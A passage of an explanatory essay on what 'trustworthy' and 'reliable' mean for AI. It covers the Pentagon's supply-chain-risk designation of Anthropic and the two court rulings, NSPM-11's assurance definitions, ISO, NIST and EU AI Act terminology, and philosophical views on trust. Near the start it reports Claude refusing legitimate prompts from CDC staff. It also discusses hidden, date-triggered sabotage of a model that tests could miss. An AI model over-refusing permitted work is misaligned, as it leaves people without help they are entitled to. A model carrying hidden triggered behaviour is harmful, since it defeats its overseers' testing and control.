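This is a better argument, because a supplier does shape a model's behaviour in training, and tests can easily miss behaviour that is rare or that begins only after a certain date. A supplier's safeguards had also caused a minor problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Nobody suggested sabotage, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but for a time the staff could not get some of the help they needed.

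The argument's weakness is that it applies to every company that trains such models. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

The Pentagon has to trust, in the Orange Book's sense, any company that trains its models, because a hidden change to a model could break its security whatever officials think of the company. To single out Anthropic, it needed evidence that Anthropic was less trustworthy than the other companies. Its main evidence was that Anthropic had criticised it in public. Anthropic's lawyers replied that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms quietly. That is a fair point, but a company that openly disagrees with its customer has a motive for sabotage that a contented supplier lacks, so public refusal seems weak evidence either way.

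The Pentagon's conduct also suggests that officials were not very afraid of sabotage. They kept Claude in use for up to six months, but that may only show how hard it was to replace, since Central Command used it that year in the campaign against Iran. The stronger evidence is an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal determinations, telling him that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

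### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic had to challenge the designations separately because each law sends disputes to a different court.

| | San Francisco district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 supply-chain security act |
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, extraction of data, or efforts to "otherwise manipulate" covered technology |
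| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco read § 3252 as covering covert acts and hacks, not a supplier's public position on contract terms. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions on achieving "Trusted Systems and Networks" described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile elements. Lin found no basis for suspecting that Anthropic would do such things. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms.

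Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She found that Hegseth had not given milder measures the consideration the law requires. These findings don't depend on how reliability or trust is defined. She left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from any supplier it chose.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude presented a national-security risk of the kind the 2018 act covers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Katsas deferred to Hegseth because he considered balancing the risks of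 a new technology part of the secretary's job.

Katsas had described those risks more fully at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes him as saying that the model was "still unpredictable" and might not work as the government wanted. Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

This is close to what Amodei said in February. Amodei thought unpredictability was a reason to keep Claude out of one kind of weapon, whereas Katsas thought it supported keeping Claude out of all the Pentagon's systems. But unpredictability would be just as good a reason to exclude every other frontier model, and in May the Pentagon had eight approved suppliers of them for its most highly classified networks. Unpredictability can justify excluding Anthropic in particular only when combined with distrust of the company. Bloomberg Government reports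 that both judges combined the two.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic "did fall" within the act's definition of a supply-chain risk. This is almost certainly a mistake for "did not", since arguing that Anthropic did fall within it would have supported the majority, and she had already criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing.

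The rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, but they are hard to reconcile. The definitions are very similar, and the government relied on much the same facts. "Manipulate" is arguably broader than "subvert", which may give the Pentagon more room under the 2018 act. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. If Anthropic has described the rule fairly, a company can be a supply-chain risk under the 2018 act even if nobody has reason to think it would commit sabotage.

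As of 20 November, the court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it would probably agree to, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The Pentagon has not softened its position. The Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reports that Michael again called the company a supply chain risk in early September, after Lin had ruled against the label.

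### Assurance in NSPM-11

While both cases were pending, Trump signed the memorandum that ordered the update to Directive 3000.09. The "Assurance" clause of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers both kinds of dependability. Agencies must assure that the AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must test, evaluate, validate and verify it. They must also ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can prevent the use of a system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

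Tate's definition of assurance covers both reliable systems and reliable suppliers, since an official can't be justifiably confident in a system that somebody else can switch off. But the two need different evidence. A test can show whether a classifier recognises a bus, but not whether its supplier will honour the contract. A programme that had only secured its supply could truthfully report progress on assurance without having tested any system.

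The supplier rule is a clear improvement on Michael's memorandum because it concerns capability instead of motive. Engineers can check whether a supplier has remote access, whether the software needs the supplier's permission to start, and whether the government holds its own copy, but they can't check whether a company is loyal. Based on the evidence in the San Francisco case, a deployed Claude model would largely pass. It is less clear whether a contractual limit on use counts as a capability to "prevent use", because it can't stop the software from running, but a department that keeps its contracts would have to obey it.

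The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. Ending a contract is a more ordinary remedy than declaring a company a security threat, but it could still punish a supplier for insisting on limits. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* interprets the memorandum as guarding against undetected flaws in models and against "overreliance" on contractors with their own agendas. This differs from the overreliance that human-factors researchers study, because hiring a second supplier would make the Pentagon less dependent on the first without making any operator more careful.

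### The memorandum's definitions

The memorandum's definitions include the four properties named in its assurance clause.

| Term | Meaning in NSPM-11 | Usual engineering meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions | Probability of doing so for a stated time under stated conditions |
| Robustness | Ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions | Ability to keep performing when inputs or conditions change, with the changes named |
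| Steerability | Ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives | No common equivalent; machine-learning researchers would call much of this alignment |
| Controllability | Ability to monitor a system and its outcomes, and to correct it as needed | In control theory, the ability to move a system from any state to any other in a finite time |

The definition of reliability contains neither a probability nor a period of time. The imagined drone, with an average of 500 hours between breakdowns, would very probably complete a ten-hour sortie, but its chance of running for 30 days without a breakdown is only 24 percent:

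e^(−720/500) ≈ 0.24

A contractor could call the system reliable under the memorandum's definition, but a commander who needed it for a month could disagree, and they could not use the definition to resolve the disagreement.

If the definition had stated a period, it would also have covered the supplier. When a contract requires a service to perform as specified for two years, withdrawing it after six months is a failure, just as a run of wrong labels would be. Without a stated period, a model can count as reliable even if it works today and is withdrawn next month.

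The memorandum's definition of controllability also omits time. 737 MAX pilots could see the stabiliser moving and had switches that stopped it, so MCAS arguably met the definition, but two crews did not regain control in time. A useful requirement would specify who has to make the correction and how quickly.

The memorandum does not specify what level of performance a robust system must maintain, or how far outside its intended conditions. It also does not specify whose objectives a steerable system should follow. This matters because a model that is easy to steer is also easy for its maker to steer, which was the Pentagon's remaining technical worry about Anthropic.

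The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the policy as assuring that fielded systems "are" robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum itself requires agencies to assure only that the systems are "designed to be", which is a weaker requirement because a classifier designed to be robust can still fail in haze.

### Who decides on use

Agreed definitions would probably not have saved the contract. The two sides exchanged draft wording for three months and seem to have understood each other well. Anthropic used "reliable" to describe the model's behaviour in one kind of weapon. Hegseth objected to a company having any say in the matter, and he did not mistake the word for a promise about supply. Defining reliability would also not have affected the restriction on surveillance.

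Anthropic might have helped matters a little more by naming an error rate, under stated conditions, at which it would lift the restriction on weapons. The Pentagon could then have treated the restriction as a test to pass instead of a veto, though the two sides would still have had to agree on who ran the test.

The Pentagon and Anthropic were mainly arguing about who decides what a model may do once the government has bought it. Both positions were reasonable, since the Pentagon can refuse a supplier's conditions and a company can refuse to sell a product for a use it thinks unsafe. Anthropic's own lawyers wrote that the two should not work together if they could not agree, and the Pentagon could have ended the contract on that basis.

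The definition of "supply chain risk" mattered because the order to remove Claude rested on it. Michael took it to cover contract terms that restrict military operations, while Lin took it to mean covert attacks. Congress could probably have settled much of the litigation by stating whether open disagreement over a contract can count. But that might not have protected Anthropic, because if Lin is right that officials wanted to make a public example of the company, they could have looked for another way to do it.

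## Shared definitions in standards and law

Written definitions are the obvious remedy when words like "trustworthy" and "reliable" cause confusion, though the two rulings on Anthropic showed that a definition doesn't always settle an argument. Engineers have worked on shared definitions since 1980, and the European Union now has a law that promotes "trustworthy" AI.

### Three definitions of trustworthiness

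The engineers' work began with a joint committee on terminology and led to the 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues. Its main term is dependability, originally defined as the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. Because every system fails sometimes, they added a second definition that uses the number of acceptable failures to decide whether a system still counts as dependable. They also found dependability essentially equivalent to trustworthiness, and complained that inventing new names for old concepts causes confusion.

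In 2022 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published two vocabularies, ISO/IEC TS 5723 on trustworthiness in general and ISO/IEC 22989 on AI. In January 2023 the US standards agency, NIST, published its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI.

| Source | Trustworthiness or dependability | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 taxonomy | Ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable | Who decides what is acceptable; fairness |
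| Both ISO/IEC vocabularies | Ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way | Whose expectations count when they conflict; whether they are high enough |
| NIST framework | Seven characteristics: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; fair, with harmful bias managed | How much of each is enough |

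Suppose an army and its contractor expect the imagined drone's classifier to label 95 percent of daylight images correctly, and a test confirms that it does. The classifier has then met their expectations in a verifiable way. Passengers on a bus that the classifier might mislabel are also stakeholders, and they expect not to be fired on. The ISO/IEC definition contains no rule for choosing between these expectations. Under the 2004 definition, somebody would have to decide how many mislabelled buses are acceptable. Under NIST's, a team could report on all seven characteristics and still not know whether to field the drone.

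The vocabularies also define reliability differently. TS 5723 defines it as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions, which is the engineering definition without the probability. NIST adopted this definition, and the White House's memorandum NSPM-11 uses nearly the same wording but omits the time. ISO/IEC 22989 defines reliability as "consistent intended behaviour and results", without specifying a time or conditions. This is closer to what machine-learning researchers measure when they ask a model the same question repeatedly.

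TS 5723 defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance under "a variety of circumstances", while ISO/IEC 22989 says "any circumstances". No drone camera could meet the second definition, because it would have to work just as well at the bottom of a lake. A contract that asked for "robustness as defined by ISO" would leave the contractor to choose which definition to meet, and only the first is achievable.

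Many other lists exist. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues compare several in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) and find gaps in most. They think the 2004 taxonomy may be too specific to computing, and that it neglects ethics. Another list has five ethical principles, such as doing good and being fair, but leaves out whether the system works.

Chance and colleagues' own definition confuses deserving trust with getting it. They count a property as a trustworthiness quality if the people concerned think it "promotes reliance or enables adoption". Read literally, that would include a soothing voice. They do want testers to assess systems against objective standards, which would exclude most such cases.

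### From ethical guidelines to Article 15

The EU's AI Act tries to turn "trustworthy" into legal duties. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) trace how the word's meaning changed between the early guidelines and the Commission's proposal for the law.

| Year | Document | Role of "trustworthy" |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Guidelines by an expert group advising the European Commission | AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, with seven requirements ranging from human oversight to accountability |
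| 2020 | The Commission's White Paper | What AI has to be before people will adopt it widely |
| 2021 | The Commission's proposal for the Act | AI whose risks are acceptable, mostly as judged by its developers before sale |
| 2024 | The Act | A stated aim, with no definition; Articles 9 to 15 contain the main technical duties |

Ho and Caals (2024) report in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* that "trustworthy" and related words appear more than 20 times in the Act. The 2019 requirements remain in a recital, an introductory passage that creates no duties of its own.

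The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring, and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. It does not cover AI used only for military purposes, so the imagined drone is exempt. But if the drone's maker also sold the classifier to a city that used it to keep heavy lorries off a weak bridge, the classifier would probably count as high-risk, because it would be a safety component in managing road traffic.

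Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its life. The instructions for use must include the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Robustness here mostly means coping with errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Machine-learning researchers use "adversarial robustness" to mean resistance to inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a model, but the article covers such inputs under cybersecurity. A supplier's excellent results for "robustness" could therefore belong under cybersecurity in the Act.

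The article sets no numbers and does not specify which measure of accuracy to use. Suppose 10,000 vehicles a day approach the bridge and 100 of them are too heavy. The classifier stops 80 of the heavy lorries, and also stops 80 lighter vehicles by mistake:

(80 + 9,820) / 10,000 = 99 percent accurate

The barrier is 99 percent accurate. It catches 80 percent of the heavy lorries, and half of the vehicles it stops are light enough to cross. All three figures are correct, but only from the 80 percent can the city's engineers learn that 20 overweight lorries a day will cross the bridge. A barrier that never closed would also be 99 percent accurate, because it would correctly let every light vehicle through.

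### The missing standards

The EU leaves such details to harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Under the request, authorities will presume that a high-risk system complies with Articles 9 to 15 as far as it conforms to the standards that cover them. A company can comply in other ways, but must then show that its system meets the requirements.

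The standards are very late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. To save time, the two bodies decided that a draft could skip its final formal vote if it did well in the public enquiry, and that any comments would be left for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this measure as exceptional and temporary.

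CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took legal effect on 14 October. The standard covers quality management, or how a company organises its work. The bridge classifier's maker could follow it and still have no agreed way to measure accuracy.

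By late October the European Parliament's researchers listed all the other standards as still in development. They include an "AI trustworthiness framework", which StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* links to the Commission's requests on accuracy, robustness, transparency, human oversight and record-keeping. Public catalogues give conflicting descriptions of its parts. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body's catalogue, lists a draft on accuracy and robustness but summarises it as being about transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as a separate part. These discrepancies are probably clerical errors or left over from an earlier plan, but they would be unhelpful to a company trying to prepare.

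The committee is also planning an overview of key terms across all the standards. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the planned overview will be for information only and will not create a presumption of compliance. If two standards defined "robustness" differently, it could show the conflict, but each definition would keep its legal effect.

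The delay is one reason the EU postponed the rules themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date of the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as traffic management, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Enforcing "an appropriate level" of accuracy before anyone had agreed how to measure it would have been hard on companies, but people affected by these systems now have to wait longer for protection.

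Europe could have taken more of its definitions from ISO and IEC. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), published by the European trade union confederation ETUC, reports that the European committee declined to develop two key standards jointly with them. There was good reason for caution, because ISO's general standard on risk management defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which could include a lost contract, while the EU AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage its risks well in ISO's sense and still leave people exposed to harm.

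### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

Laux and colleagues mainly object that the Act equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. A developer identifies a system's risks, reduces them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is, the system can go on sale as trustworthy AI. For many high-risk systems, the developer can make this judgement without an outside auditor, even though it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

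They also object that trustworthiness has to be maintained after the sale, through controls, communication and accountability. They doubt that the Act will win people's trust, which was part of its purpose. They describe how Britain required detailed annual reports to Parliament on laboratory animal use, to show that researchers deserved trust, but the reports seem only to have increased public mistrust. Some groups also have good reasons to distrust institutions that others accept, for example because those institutions have discriminated against them.

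The Act's approach has a precedent in safety engineering, where engineers also judge a system by whether its risk is tolerable. A law also needs a threshold that an inspector can check. Ho and Caals add that people can't investigate every system they depend on. For example, a patient has no practical way to examine a hospital's diagnostic software. The Act therefore divides the work among developers, users and regulators, and its requirements serve as "proxies of trustworthiness". Ho and Caals don't expect the standard proxies to be adequate for experimental systems that companies are still testing in the real world.

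The Act requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life and to monitor it after sale, which partly answers the objection about time. *Beyond trustworthy AI* notes that the Act sets no explicit policy goal for human trust, and treats this as a reason for deeper reflection. The lack of such a goal could equally be an advantage, for the same reasons that defence programmes shouldn't simply aim to increase trust.

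The objection about who judges is much harder to answer. Engineers normally use "tolerable risk" to mean a level set by society or a regulator. BAE Systems and the Nimrod's project team judged the aircraft's risks themselves, and neither had to convince a sceptical inspector. A city council might accept 20 overweight lorries a day on a strong bridge and none on a weak one. The classifier's developer is poorly placed to make that choice.

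Standards could leave developers with less choice, but that makes it important who writes the standards. In May 2025 a complainant asked the European Commission for the affiliations of the experts on the European committee, and for the agendas and minutes of one of its working groups, according to a European Ombudsman inquiry document. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that officials attend the committee's meetings but do not draft the standards, and that the Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act before giving it legal effect. That review is a real check, but it comes after the experts have made most of the choices.

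### Trusting people and relying on machines

Some philosophers think the term "trustworthy AI" is a mistake however carefully the law defines it, because nobody can trust a machine. The idea goes back to Annette Baier's essay "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), in which she argued that to trust people is to rely on their goodwill, not just their habits. For example, Immanuel Kant's daily walk was so punctual that his neighbours used it as a clock. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never agreed to keep time for them.

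The philosopher Mark Ryan applied this distinction to AI in 2020. He argued that AI cannot be trustworthy in the way a person can, because it has no feelings towards anyone and can't be held responsible for what it does. In his view, a reasoned prediction that AI will perform well is only reliance. He also thought that calling AI trustworthy encourages people to see it as human and draws attention away from the responsibility of those who build and use it.

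When the guidelines came out in 2019, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the EU's expert group, wrote that machines cannot be trustworthy and that "trustworthy AI" was a marketing story.

Part of this dispute is about words. Baier uses "reliance" for an attitude, that of counting on something, while human-factors researchers use it for behaviour. What Lee and See call trust is close to what Baier calls reliance. A pilot who confidently expects the autopilot to hold its altitude trusts it in Lee and See's sense but only relies on it in Baier's, though the choice of term doesn't affect how the pilot should fly.

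The distinction matters after something goes wrong. If the drone's classifier labels a bus as a truck, the crew have no reason to feel betrayed by the classifier, but they have good reason to feel betrayed by its maker if the maker knew about the problem and hid it. Ryan is right that a report on "untrustworthy AI" could make it easier to overlook the maker.

One reply is that people already trust things that are not human. Ho and Caals give the example of a hospital with thorough and up-to-date procedures. An inspector might call it reliable, but patients might still not trust it if they thought the staff did not care about them or would not follow the procedures. So trust in a hospital is more than a prediction about its performance.

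This reply works for institutions because they contain people who can care and take responsibility, but it doesn't show that software can do either. It does suggest that "trustworthy AI" in the Act can sensibly be read as describing the whole arrangement, including the companies and public bodies that answer for the system. The Act puts its duties on these organisations.

"Trustworthy" means more than "reliable", because a system can reliably do something unsafe or unfair. The distinction is less clear for advanced AI models, because a developer who argues that a dangerous model will behave as intended is making a claim about something like its motives. That is closer to Baier's subject than a claim about a pump would be, even if the model has no goodwill and nobody can blame it.

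### Cooperation without agreement

Sociologists offer a reason to leave some words loosely defined. In 1989 Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer published a study of an early twentieth-century zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted specimens to test his ideas about evolution. Its patron, Annie Alexander, wanted a record of California's disappearing wildlife, and the trappers wanted money. They cooperated for years without agreeing on the purpose of the specimens.

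Star and Griesemer called the specimens and maps that these groups shared "boundary objects". A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, but stable enough for all of them to recognise it as the same thing. The word "trustworthy" can work in the same way. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) treats trustworthiness as the result of a ten-step development process. The process begins with a research idea that the head of a laboratory reviews, includes verification and validation at every step, and ends with monitoring in service. An official from the agency and a lawyer from the Commission could plan a research programme on trustworthy AI together, even though the official is thinking of completed reviews and the lawyer of acceptable risks to the public.

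Loose definitions of trustworthiness do little harm while each group works to its own standard. A research budget can fund better tests, clearer displays and safer designs without anyone deciding which of them count as work on trustworthiness. If the planners had to agree on a definition first, they might spend the first year doing so.

Grinnell let collectors catch an animal for any reason, but he required them to record where and when they caught it, in the form he prescribed, because a skin was of little scientific use without those details. The draft European framework has a similar design. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it combines common terms with a method for adapting them to particular users, fields and applications. This could work well if each claim includes the adapted definition, so that a buyer sees "catches 80 percent of overweight lorries, in daylight"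 and not just "accurate".

A loosely defined word becomes dangerous when someone has to act on it and can't tell which meaning the speaker intended, as happened to VIPER's customers with "proof". Contracts, certificates and court orders all carry this danger, because payment, permission or punishment can depend on how people read a word in them.

A loosely defined term can also hide a disagreement about values, as it did in the EU's expert group. Metzinger helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. By his account, other members objected to the term, and the final guidelines discussed these uses only as "critical concerns". Readers of the guidelines could see that the group agreed AI should be trustworthy, but not that its members disagreed over whether some uses should be banned however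 well the technology worked.
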